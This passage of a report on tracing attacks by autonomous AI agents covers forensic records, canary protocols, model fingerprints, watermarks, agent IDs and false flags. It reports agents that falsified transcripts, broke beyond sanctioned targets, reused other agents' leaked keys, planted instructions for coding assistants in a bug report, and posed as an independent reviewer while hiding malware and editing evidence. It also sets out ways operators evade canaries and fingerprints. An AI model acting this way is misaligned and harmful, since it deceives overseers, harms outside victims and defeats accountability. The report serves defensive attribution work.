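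The 7 percent figure applies to whole transcripts, most of which contained only a few false entries. A randomly chosen entry is therefore very likely to be genuine. An entry about a crime is less certain, because a run that expects an investigation has the most reason to falsify that kind of entry. The victim's logs provide a partial check, since changing a transcript at OpenAI does not change which commands reached Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning also helps, because a search found no attempts to manipulate it and agents often described their falsifications openly in it.

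Falsifying a new entry is also easier than removing an old one. Many agents tried to erase earlier actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had changed the real transcripts by 13 July. They cannot rule it out for later dates, because the agents later broke further into OpenAI's systems. The copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit the board. Investigators should therefore copy such records as early as possible, preferably to a place the suspects can't reach.

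### What a seized machine can show

A host state may have to work without an operator's help, starting from a computer it has seized. Gruber and Hilgert studied what OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the MJ Rathbun agent, leaves on a disk (*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). They installed it on a virtual machine and carried out one action at a time, such as setting it up or giving it a task. After each action, they saved a complete image of the disk and compared it with the previous one to see which files had changed.

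Most of the evidence was in a single hidden folder:

| Record | What it can show | How it can be lost or mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session transcripts | Messages, commands, results and any reasoning the model provider returned | Someone may have altered them; ordinary deletion only renames the file |
| Settings and their backups | The model, tools and permissions, and some earlier versions | Backups give only approximate dates for a change |
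| Memory and character files | What the agent had noted and how it was meant to behave | The agent or a person can edit them at any time |
| Records of scheduled tasks | Actions that ran without a fresh request | An agent may use another file for the same purpose |
| Register of subagents (helpers that an agent starts) | Which helper received which task, and when | Entries may disappear after about an hour |
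| Runtime logs, in a separate folder | When runs and commands started and ended | OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours |

OpenClaw uses "session" for a long-lived conversation and "run" for the handling of a single request within it, so one run in this report's sense may include many OpenClaw runs. Each session and each command has an identifier, which lets investigators connect entries in different files. If a log contains a command that the transcript lacks, someone may have tampered with the transcript. OpenClaw deletes old logs when it starts up or when its logging settings change, so police who seize a machine should copy the disk before anyone restarts the program.

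Gruber and Hilgert then trace each important action backwards to whatever prompted it, and place it in one of four grades. Applied to the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the grades would work like this:

- Directly instructed: the operator had told the agent to write the post.
- Interpretively derived: the operator had given a vaguer instruction, such as to deal with people who rejected its code, and the agent took this to include the post.
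- Autonomously initiated: the agent decided to write the post without any such request.
- Indeterminate: the surviving records do not allow a choice between the other grades.

The session transcript could have shown Shambaugh whether the operator sent a message just before the post. It would probably also have shown which model was in use, since OpenClaw records model changes within a session. This could have identified the weights behind the post even though the operator kept switching providers.

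The grades are harder to apply when agents give one another orders. OpenAI told the agents to use only a specified flaw in a specified target, so it did not directly instruct the search for Hugging Face credentials. But if MARB051 assigned that search, it was not entirely 38148c's own idea either. An investigator would need to record who gave each instruction and how closely the action followed it.

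When one OpenClaw agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the parent's instructions as messages from a user, so an investigator might mistakenly conclude that a person had ordered the action. Gruber and Hilgert avoid this by matching the subagent's session to the command in the parent's transcript that created it. In a tenant with no human operator, investigators could repeat this step from parent to parent until they reached a message from outside, or a run that had acted without one. But OpenClaw's records link agents only to the subagents they start. If two independent agents exchanged orders over a message board, investigators would have to match their messages, as Wijk and colleagues did.

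Even a complete set of files would leave some doubt about why an agent acted. Many providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact text the model received at each step. Rerunning the task may not help either, because an agent can respond to the same request in different ways. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. If investigators gave a seized copy the same task and it did not attack the hospital, that would be weak evidence that the original run hadn't done so.

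## Marking copies in advance and tracing a live agent to its session

Logs and seized disks contain only what an agent happened to leave behind. Investigators can create more evidence by putting a distinctive signal, called a canary, where an agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to its model, it ends up in the logs of the company that hosts the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* presents a procedure that uses canaries to find the account behind an agent that is still active.

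### How the canary protocol works

The protocol involves five parties. The agent harms a victim, who reports it. The operator has an account with a model provider, which hosts the model and logs every request with its time, session and account. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, handles the investigation. The authority has evidence of the attack and the provider has the account records, so they combine their information in four steps:

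1. The authority picks some canaries at random, keeps the choice secret and puts them in content that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read the content, then sends the canaries and a short time window to every participating provider.
3. Each provider counts how many of the canaries appear in each session that was active in the window.
4. The provider lists the sessions that reach a set threshold, best matches first. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for legal action.

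Neither the agent nor its operator has to cooperate. The authority also doesn't need to know which company hosts the model, although fingerprinting the model could help it decide which company to ask first.

Planting a canary is easy if the agent accepts messages. If the hospital's ransom note gave a contact address, for example, the hospital could reply with an invented case number. Otherwise the authority must guess where the agent will go next. If the agent is working through a network one computer at a time, the authority can leave a file on the next computer, with an alarm that records when someone opens it. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't incriminate anyone else.

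A lexical canary is an exact piece of text, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The provider can find it with a text search, but not if the agent's software summarises the message or the operator filters out anything that resembles a code. A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as a caller's anger or a web page's layout. It can survive rewording, but the provider needs a classifier to detect it.

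A single semantic canary, such as an angry caller, can't identify a particular session because many ordinary sessions include one. The authority therefore draws k properties from a longer list, and the provider reports any session that has at least m of those k. The protocol assumes that a hostile operator may know the whole list, k and m, but not which properties the authority drew.

### How well it worked in tests

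The researchers tested the protocol on three kinds of agent. The conversation tests used synthetic twelve-turn chats, in which a language model rewrote one user message for each canary in a particular writing pattern. The web tests used real pages, rewritten to include properties such as the look of a local business's site. For the cyber tests, an agent built on the small open-weight model Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into fifteen practice websites and find a hidden string in each.

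Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The provider's search found every code that reached the model, and most ordinary ways of processing a web page kept the visible ones. When the researchers gave the cyber agent a filter instructed to remove canaries, its success rate on the websites fell from 46 to 9 percent. But some operators could reword everything instead, which would prevent an exact match with a smaller drop in the success rate.

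The table gives the results when the authority planted five semantic canaries. "Rephrasing" means the operator reworded all incoming content without knowing the list of properties. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knew the list and changed every listed property it found into a different one.

| Agent | Canaries needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
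| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting had little effect on web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in menus, headings and text, while a chat message may show a property only once. Planting more canaries helps. With nine canaries and a threshold of four, the provider found 99.4 percent of marked conversations, and 47 percent after targeted rewriting.

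Evasion also damaged the content the agent needed. In one test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In the cyber tests with six canaries, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent. The size of that drop is a rough estimate, because even without evasion the success rate ranged from 21 percent in tests with five canaries to 50 percent in tests with three.

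An operator who also knows the threshold can prevent attribution by discarding every session that contains enough listed properties to match. But ordinary content often contains enough of them too, so at strict settings the operator would have to discard 84 percent of unmarked conversations, 46 percent of web pages and 43 percent of cyber sessions. That would probably be impractical for a scammer who talks to hundreds of people, though an intruder interested in one hospital might accept it.

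The detection rates may be somewhat too high. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. They also chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results for several settings.

### False matches and the search window

Suppose the authority plants nine semantic canaries and requires seven. Each property appears by chance in 20 percent of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. The probability that an innocent session contains at least seven is:

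36 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8² + 9 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8 + 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.00031

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly seven, eight and nine matches, and 36 is the number of ways to choose seven properties from nine. About 3 in 10,000 innocent sessions would therefore match on at least seven properties.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how many sessions the provider searches, since about one false match is likely for every 3,200 sessions. Suppose a provider handles 500 short sessions per second. If the authority knows only that the agent read the canaries within a ten-minute window, the provider must search 300,000 sessions and will find about 94 false matches. A ten-second window contains 5,000 sessions and would produce one or two. The hospital therefore needs to record exactly when the agent read its message.

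A shorter window helps less if sessions last for hours, because every session running during the window stays in the search. With 100,000 long sessions running at once, about 31 would match by chance even in a one-second window. The authority could then plant a second, newly drawn set of canaries. If the two results were independent, the chance that at least one innocent session matched both times would be about 1 percent.

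Real properties are not independent, however. A page that looks like an online shop is also likely to have many navigation menus. *Who Owns This Agent?* acknowledges that the frequency of each property does not determine how often they occur together. In its cyber tests, the classifier detected each property in 22.5 percent of unmarked sessions on average. If the properties were independent, a set of seven would appear together in about 3 of 100,000 sessions. The measured rate was 1.8 percent, or about 600 times as high. All the sessions came from the same fifteen websites, which probably made the overlap unusually large. But at a rate of 1.8 percent, even the ten-second window would give about 90 false matches.

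A random code avoids this problem because an innocent session is extremely unlikely to contain the code. The hospital could therefore plant both types and treat a match on the semantic canaries alone as a lead.

Even a correct match shows only that a session read the canary. If one run locked the hospital's records and another is negotiating the ransom, a canary in the hospital's reply will identify the negotiator. If the negotiator posts the reply on a shared message board, like the one the agents used in the Hugging Face attack, every run that reads the post may also match.

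### Why the protocol does not reach the tenant

The protocol needs an honest provider that hosts the model and keeps logs. It covers open-weight models if the operator rents them from a hosting company, but not models that a tenant runs from its own weights.

For such a population, someone would have to mark the copies before the tenant gets them, or give each run an identifier that outsiders can check.

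### A different mark in each copy

A developer that gives its model to several holders can train a different secret set of questions and answers into each copy. If a copy later turns up somewhere it shouldn't be, the developer asks it the questions and checks which set its answers match. Researchers call these marks fingerprints too, although the developer has to add them, unlike the natural fingerprints that investigators measure.

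The answers must be unusual enough to identify the copy, but training a model to give bizarre answers to normal questions makes it worse at other tasks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) instead use sensible answers that the model would rarely give. They rank the model's possible next tokens by probability and set aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80 percent of the total probability. They then choose one of the next three at random.

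This method embedded 24,576 question-and-answer pairs in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of performance. Earlier methods had embedded at most about a hundred. In a test with 8,192 pairs, over 60 percent survived fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

A survival rate of 60 percent is enough to recognise a mark. Under the method's assumptions, a model without the mark gives each secret answer at most a third of the time, so its chance of giving the secret answer to more than 60 of 100 questions is below one in a million.

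Other methods vary widely in how well their marks survive fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning erased all of one older method's marks but none of those made by another, instructional fingerprinting. *KinGuard* (2026) found instructional fingerprinting unreliable after fine-tuning, so a good result on one model and dataset may not apply to others.

Marking hundreds of copies also used to require a separate training run for each. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that turns a written description of a mark, such as a trigger phrase and a user number, into a small change to the weights. A developer could use it to mark each copy when releasing it.

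### Holders who compare their copies

Holders can find marks by comparing copies. If three holders ask their copies the same question and one answer is odd, they have probably found a mark, and they can give the majority's answer instead. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each mark to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of copies shares some marks.

Suppose there are 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks, and each copy has a 24.3 percent chance of getting each mark, as in the experiment with groups of three. Any three copies will share about 29 marks. If their holders refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, only those 29 marks still work. Each of the three copies has all 29, while an innocent copy has about seven, so the developer can identify at least one of the group. The developer could not do this if the group also refused questions on which all its copies agreed.

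The number of marks needed to guarantee success grows slowly with the number of copies, but very quickly with the size of the group. For a group of K copies, it is proportional to 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, which is 32 for two copies and 16,384 for four. Nasery and colleagues expect groups to stay small because a group has to run every question through all its copies. But a tenant already runs several hundred copies, so it could compare ten of them with fairly little extra computation, and the guarantee would then require an impossible number of marks.

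Holders can also average the weights of their copies to blur the marks. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several parties train together, found that simply marking each copy does not protect against this. Stronger marks can reduce a model's accuracy. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested marks on models that detect interference with satellite navigation, and identified the source of a single leaked copy in every trial with 10 or 40 copies. Designing the marks to withstand two cooperating holders reduced each copy's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points. For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes marking the copies so that combining them produces a model that doesn't work.

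A single holder may be able to hide the marks without a partner. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten marking methods, including the one that can embed 24,576 pairs. A model that has memorised a secret answer is unusually confident about it, so the holder's software can detect and suppress such answers. The attacks hid all the marks for eight of the methods, 94 percent for another and 65 percent for the last, with little effect on normal use.

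But suppressing an answer this way does not remove the mark from the weights, so the secret questions might work again if the host state seized a copy and ran it on its own machines without the tenant's software.

### Marks in text and in the weights

Investigators can read a mark made of secret questions only by putting those questions to the attacking copy. A watermark instead leaves a statistical pattern in whatever a copy writes, so a ransom note, for example, might be enough to identify the copy that wrote it.

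A normal watermark depends on the software that picks each word, and anyone who runs the model can remove that software. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the watermark in the weights instead, by changing the model's final layer so that it slightly favours certain words in certain contexts. The developer then checks whether a text is more probable under the marked model than under the original. This detected at least 99 percent of marked texts, with false alarms on 1 percent of unmarked ones. The developer must keep the original weights private, so the method won't work for open-weight models that are already public, and a tenant might well use one of those.

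Fine-tuning weakens this kind of watermark as well. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the watermark in *OpenMarkX* to resist fine-tuning, but its detection rate still dropped to 70 percent after 300 steps and 37 percent after 1,500, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

Both projects tested whether a text came from a marked model, not which of many marked copies wrote it. A developer could presumably give each copy its own secret pattern. But checking the ransom note against 400 patterns, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, would wrongly flag about four copies.

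*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a way to mark a model by rearranging and rescaling its weights without changing its outputs. A developer can give each client a different arrangement and use it to identify the source of a leaked file. The ransom note would contain no trace of such a mark, but the weights on a seized server would, unless the tenant had rearranged them again.

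### What happens when someone duplicates a marked copy

A mark in the weights is part of the file, so anyone who copies the file also copies the mark. Suppose a developer had put a different mark in each of the tenant's 400 copies, and each copy was handling three of the 1,200 runs. Reading the attacker's mark would narrow the search to three runs, providing 8.6 of the 10.2 bits that investigators need. But if the tenant had grown by copying itself from one installation, every copy would have the same mark, and reading it would provide no information about which run attacked the hospital.

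The mark could still show where the tenant came from. If the developer had given that mark to one company, investigators would know that the population started from that company's copy, but not whether the company had released it deliberately, lost it to theft or failed to notice that it had copied itself.

### Marks in an agent's choices

Text watermarks are little help in tracing an intruder's commands. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that much of a model's wording disappears when software turns its output into a structured action, so they put the mark in the choice of action. At each step, the scaffold asks the model for a list of possible next actions with their probabilities, and uses a secret key to choose among them. Over time, each action occurs as often as it would have without the key, so the agent should perform about as well. Someone with the key can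 read a hidden number from the sequence of choices, even if part of the log is missing.

Since the scaffold adds this mark, an operator could give each run a different number. Copying the weights would not copy it.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method that ties the mark to a new session identifier for each run, mainly to make the mark harder to forge. From a single run, the method correctly identified the agent's owner in 42 of 50 simulated household tasks and 13 of 30 simulated shopping tasks. In the rest, it gave no answer rather than a wrong one. When the logs of five runs were combined, it identified the owner correctly every time. Combining logs helps to identify an owner, but it isn't an option for investigators trying to identify a single run.

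The method's hidden number has eight bits, enough for 256 owners, but numbering 1,200 runs would take eleven. The mark is also easy to defeat. After the researchers deleted 30 percent of the steps in each household log, they could not identify the owner from any single run, and when they removed the session identifier, every test failed. The check also needs a log of the actions the agent could have taken at each step, with their probabilities, and the hospital has no such log. A tenant that controls its own scaffold could turn the mark off before an attack.

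### Agent IDs, signatures and attestation

Identifiers outside the weights can also differ for each run. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every instance, roughly one chat session, its own ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number that leads to its maintenance history. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as who runs the system, its standing instructions and any earlier incidents. It could also link to the instance that created the current one, so investigators could follow a chain of helper instances back to the run that started it.

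*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator stop one program without shutting down the computer. A host state would need a similar identifier to end one run and leave the others running.

Under the scheme in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), developers and deployers would set up such IDs together, and the deployer would attach them to an agent's outputs. The ID that outsiders see may differ from the one used internally. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet, from local ones, which work only within one organisation's systems. Even if the hospital recorded a global ID, it might still need the host state or the tenant to look up the run.

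The hospital would also have to know that the ID was genuine. According to Chan and colleagues, this requires that nobody changed the ID in transit, that its stated author issued it, that it belongs to this instance, and that the author is trustworthy. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two. The third fails if one run uses another's ID, which could happen by accident if someone duplicates a run with its whole context. No technique can guarantee that the author is trustworthy, and if the tenant issues its own IDs, the author is one of the suspects.

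If each run signed every request with its own private key, the signatures would provide evidence about individual commands. The agents in the Hugging Face attack began to sign their messages to one another in much the same way. An intruder has no reason to sign a break-in, so the hospital would probably receive no signature. But the host state could send all the tenant's traffic through a gateway that blocks unsigned requests and records the rest. Every command that left through the gateway would then be linked to a key.

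Hardware attestation proves what software a machine was running. The machine has a chip with a private key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads, and the chip signs that hash together with a random number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old report. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of approved software. If the software also hashes the model's weights, the report can show which model was loaded.

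Attestation does not show what instructions a run received or what it did. Two servers with the same software report the same hash, although their chips' keys can distinguish the servers. Two runs on one server share both the hash and the keys.

| Identifier | Who must cooperate | What it proves | If someone steals the key | If the copy is unregistered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent ID | The deployer, and the services that record the ID | Which run the issuer says was acting | The thief can issue valid IDs in the deployer's name | It has no valid ID, and services can only refuse or restrict it |
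| Signed action | Whoever registers the keys, the scaffold, and the gateway or service that checks signatures | That someone with the run's key signed this exact request | The thief's requests look like the run's own | It signs nothing, or uses a key that nobody can link to a run |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the machine's owner, and whoever keeps the list of approved software | That a genuine chip reported this software | The thief can send false reports from another machine | Its machine sends no report, or reports software that is not on the list |

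Cancelling a stolen key prevents later misuse but doesn't reveal who sent the earlier requests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that some ID systems have a more damaging weakness, which is that a thief could break into the body that certifies everyone's keys. The thief could then create valid identities for runs that never existed.

Attestation and signatures are more useful together. If the approved software creates a new key for each run, keeps it where the agent can't read it and signs the run's log with it, the host state can connect an action to one run on one machine. That would provide all 10.2 bits, but only for machines in the system. If the attack came from an unregistered copy, complete logs could rule out every registered run without showing where the attacker was.

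## False flags, borrowed credentials and blaming the wrong copy

Investigators can blame the wrong copy even when nobody has tried to mislead them. This happens easily when agents leave passwords or keys where other agents can find them, because an agent that uses another's credentials shows up in the logs as that other agent.

### Agents that pick up one another's keys

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had seven models attack simulated company networks in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions, across 10 runs, that agents took against real people and services outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

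GPT-5.6 Sol used a borrowed identity in its run. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that another lab's agent had left public, and used it to check whether a system in the test network was fetching updates from GitHub. The other lab was almost certainly Anthropic, since Mythos 5 took all the other unsanctioned actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that one Mythos 5 agent had deliberately published its GitHub credentials so that other agents taking the same test could use them. This may have been the same token, but OpenAI does not say.

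GitHub's records would probably show only one account. An investigator who grouped activity by credentials would therefore treat runs of two companies' models as one actor, and might well attribute all the activity to the model that had opened the account. The investigator would still be right about the operator, because AISI ran both models. But that would be luck, since a stranger could also have picked up the token.

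A key can also pass from one agent to a later one. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents running a different OpenAI model gained control of Artifactory, the company's internal package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, earlier agents had left a signing key there, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging login tokens. Anyone who could reach that part of the service could read these files without logging in. The new agents decrypted the key and issued themselves an administrator's token, which Artifactory accepted as genuine.

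Agents with different weights had broken in again, but clustering by this key would suggest a single intruder who had kept administrator access for six days, perhaps through a program hidden on the server. The mistake would also affect the response, because shutting down the model behind the earlier attack would leave the newer model running, and searching for hidden programs would leave the stolen key working.

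Agents can also leave similar traces without any contact with each other. iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used the same technique as GPT-5.6 Sol, using a public tunnelling service to give outside access to attack tools on a private machine.

Even the choice of target was misleading. Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the test because of chance matches in keywords and domain names. In separate tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI, a target's invented name matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. An investigator who looked for someone with a motive to attack these people would have found nobody or, worse, suspected someone innocent.

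A credential is good evidence of what its user could access. Investigators need to know who else could have read it, and since when, before they treat it as evidence of who the user was.

### Two human precedents

People who want to frame someone else can exploit the same weakness. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The attackers had made it resemble the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The part that wiped files worked much like an earlier Lazarus program and had an identical Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's programming tools list the tools and versions used to build a program. Such a match would normally mean that both programs came from the same development setup, according to the security company Kaspersky's research blog, Securelist. *Deterrence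 with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites American officials who said the attackers also used North Korean internet addresses.

The header did not match the rest of the file, which showed that it was fake. It listed an old version of the tools, Visual Studio 6, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only the 2010 version produces. Kaspersky's researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. They also found another version of the malware with a header that looked genuine. Its developers had apparently compiled it less than two hours after the attack, and in their hurry had probably forgotten to add the fake header.

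Kaspersky noticed the match with Lazarus on 13 February and distrusted it from the start because it seemed too good to be true. A day later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) also raised the possibility of a false flag, since the code overlapped with that of several unrelated groups. Kaspersky published its evidence about the header in March.

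Clearing Lazarus did not identify the attacker. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (2021) says that analysts found different clues at different times and blamed groups from Russia, Iran, China and North Korea. In March 2018, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the question open, but noted that the attackers' hosting company and privacy service matched earlier operations by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group.

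American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, that same year. The US Department of Justice did not announce charges against six GRU officers until October 2020, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* (2020) reports that prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed false flag. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) names the group as Sandworm and reports that it was identified through its mistakes, such as reusing infrastructure. Sofacy and Sandworm both belong to the GRU, so Kaspersky's clue led to the right agency but probably the wrong group within it.

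Turla, a hacking group probably based in Russia, used Iranian hackers' real tools instead of imitating them. In November 2017, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described Turla's use of two programs, Neuron and Nautilus. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency (NSA), concluded in October 2019 that both were very likely Iranian. Turla had broken into the Iranians' systems and taken code, passwords and lists of victims. It also had the cryptographic keys needed to send commands to Iranian programs on victims' computers. The Iranians almost certainly did not know that Turla was using their tools.

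Turla's use of the code and keys exposed it, since they were authentic and examining them would not have done so. Some victims also had Snake, Turla's own malware. On other victims' machines, someone using an address associated with Iranian hackers had installed the program, and Turla's servers had connected to it later. Investigators also recovered a log showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for one of the Iranian backdoors, whose locations would have been known to the people who planted them.

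Correcting the record took 23 months. In the meantime, an analyst who treated Neuron as a sign of Turla could have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion, so the borrowing could mislead in both directions. Turla may not have meant to frame anyone. Baliga and colleagues describe it as hiding its origin, but the advisory and the NSA's version of it, *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019), emphasise that the Iranian tools gave Turla access to more victims.

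### Four ways to frame a tenant

Someone could try to make the hospital's government blame the tenant for an attack the tenant did not commit. The table lists four methods, starting with the one that probably takes the fewest resources if the tenant uses a public model.

| Method | Likely cost | Why it could convince | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the same weights elsewhere | Low for public weights, very high if someone must steal them | The fingerprint is authentic | The other machine or its payments, or complete records that clear the tenant |
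| Reusing the tenant's leaked tools or credentials | Low if they are public, high if someone must break in to get them | The tools and keys are authentic | Logs of who else had them, and connections from unfamiliar servers |
| Imitating the tenant's style | Low for a rough imitation, high for one that survives careful tests | The names, wording and habits look familiar | Tests of features that the imitator did not think to copy |
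| Manipulating one of the tenant's agents | Uncertain, because the agent may refuse or report the attempt | One of the tenant's runs really does carry out the attack | The run's transcript, if it includes the outside instruction |

Imitated style is the easiest of these to expose, because investigators can test it with the hospital's evidence and a copy of the model. The forger copies the features that investigators are known to check, such as a name or a way of commenting code, and may overlook others. The false flag in Olympic Destroyer failed this way. A forger could do better by training another model on the tenant's writing, but that model would probably still differ from the tenant's in some choices.

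Leaked tools are harder to recognize as a false flag because the tools are genuine. Investigators would have to look at how the attacker used them, as they did with Turla. An attacker who searched the tenant's old servers for a program that the tenant's own runs could have found in their notes would look like an outsider. But this clue would be weaker than in the Turla case, because one of the tenant's own new runs might lack those notes and have to search too.

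If someone had manipulated the run, all the evidence at the hospital would correctly lead to the tenant. Only the tenant's own records could show that the idea came from outside, and the host would still have to decide how much to blame the run for complying.

The manipulator could be another agent. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) also describes a fake message that Mythos 5 left for the next agent, stating that its malicious code had approval. AISI judged the most serious attacks unsuccessful, but one agent offered accounts and files to others working on the same task, and later agents used them. An agent may be easier to recruit with help on its own task than with an order.

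Running the same weights elsewhere is the hardest method to expose, though it may take the least effort. An attacker who needs a capable model anyway can choose the one the tenant uses. Investigators will then find an authentic fingerprint that leads to the wrong party. They will not find a mismatch like the one in Olympic Destroyer, because every feature that depends on the weights is genuine. The scaffold and instructions might differ from the tenant's, but an attacker could copy those too if they were public.

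Watermarks have a similar weakness, because a stolen copy keeps its mark and still points to the tenant. If the tenant's agents take writing requests from the public, a forger may not even need the weights. The forger could ask an agent for a stern letter demanding payment and send it to the hospital as a ransom note. The watermark would correctly show which model wrote the text, but not who sent it or why.

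A digital signature offers more protection, because a forger cannot reuse it elsewhere if the signed message includes the time and the recipient.

### "Another copy did it"

A guilty tenant can use all of these possibilities in its own defence. If its weights are public, it can truthfully say that anyone could have run them. States already have a similar excuse. Singer and Friedman, quoted by Baliga and colleagues, argue that hackers elsewhere have a reason to work through computers in China, because others will suspect the Chinese government, and that this also helps Chinese hackers deny their own attacks. In 2009, the researchers who traced the GhostNet spying operation to China listed among the possible culprits both the Chinese government and another state working from China to mislead them.

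The defence that another copy attacked can refer to a copy outside the tenant, which would clear every run inside it. It can also refer to another run inside the tenant, which would clear only the suspected run and leave a culprit on the host state's territory.

Whether an outside copy is a plausible source of the operation depends on who else had the weights. If the model is public, there may be too many candidates to check. If the developer gave the weights only to this tenant, the other copy would have to be the developer's or stolen, and investigators could look for signs of theft. In either case, the existence of other copies only makes the defence possible, and the tenant would still need evidence that its own runs did not carry out the operation.

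Complete logs would be the best evidence. They would have to cover every run on every machine, including its network traffic, and the host state would have to store them where the runs could not change them. Suppose the logs capture a random 90 percent of what the tenant does, about the share of message-board activity that OpenAI's transcripts captured. If one of the tenant's runs carried out the attack in a single step, the logs would have a 10 percent chance of missing it. Logs with no trace of the attack would therefore be ten times as probable if the tenant was innocent. A longer attack would be more likely to leave a trace. But if the guilty run could choose to work in the unlogged 10 percent, or delete its entries afterwards, logs with no trace would be almost as probable if the tenant was guilty as if it was innocent.

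Logs also need to identify individual runs. Until early July, OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so a record of its use could not show which workload had used it.

The host state could check whether the logs are complete by comparing the processor time that the tenant used, or paid for, with the time that its logged runs needed. A large surplus would mean that some runs were not logged. But this check is too coarse to clear all 1,200 runs, because even if the two totals agreed to within 1 percent, the difference could hide twelve runs of average size. It also covers only the machines the host knows about, and a tenant with its own money could rent a server abroad.

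A private key that only one run holds can incriminate that run more easily than it can clear it. Ransom messages signed with the key make the run an obvious suspect, but a different signature doesn't rule it out, because the run may have made a second key. To clear the run, the tenant would need evidence that someone else controlled the attacker's key. The host state could test for this by pausing all of the tenant's machines without warning while the hospital sent the attacker a new question. An answer signed with the attacker's key during the pause would show that someone outside the paused machines held the key.

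Even that would not clear every run, because one of them might have carried out the attack and then given the key away. Silence during the pause would be weaker evidence, since an outsider who noticed the pause could stop answering to make the tenant look guilty. A key identifies a copy only if no one else has obtained it, and Turla and the agents of 19 July both obtained other people's keys. Hardware that uses a key without releasing it, as in attestation, would make copying the key much harder.

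Testimony from other copies is very weak evidence. In the most serious case at AISI, a Mythos 5 agent opened a second GitHub account, posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed its own malicious code. When a user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent replied from the second account that it had found none. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison, the agent planned to delay this reply so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". If 300 accounts claiming to be separate copies all said that a run had been busy elsewhere, one run might control them all, or they might belong to 300 runs that were equally willing to lie.

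The same agent tampered with the evidence. iTnews reports that after the warning, it replaced the malicious part of its code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. AISI also found that it had edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An investigator who looked only at the final version of the page would have seen a different account of events from the one in the agent's transcript.

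A missing record proves little for either side. Logs disappear for ordinary reasons, such as OpenClaw's automatic deletions or the resets in OpenAI's tests. A gap is more suspicious if it covers exactly the hours of the attack, on machines that otherwise kept good records. But someone who had broken into the tenant's systems to steal its tools could have deleted the logs for those hours to make the tenant look guilty. Investigators would need to know who could have created the gap.

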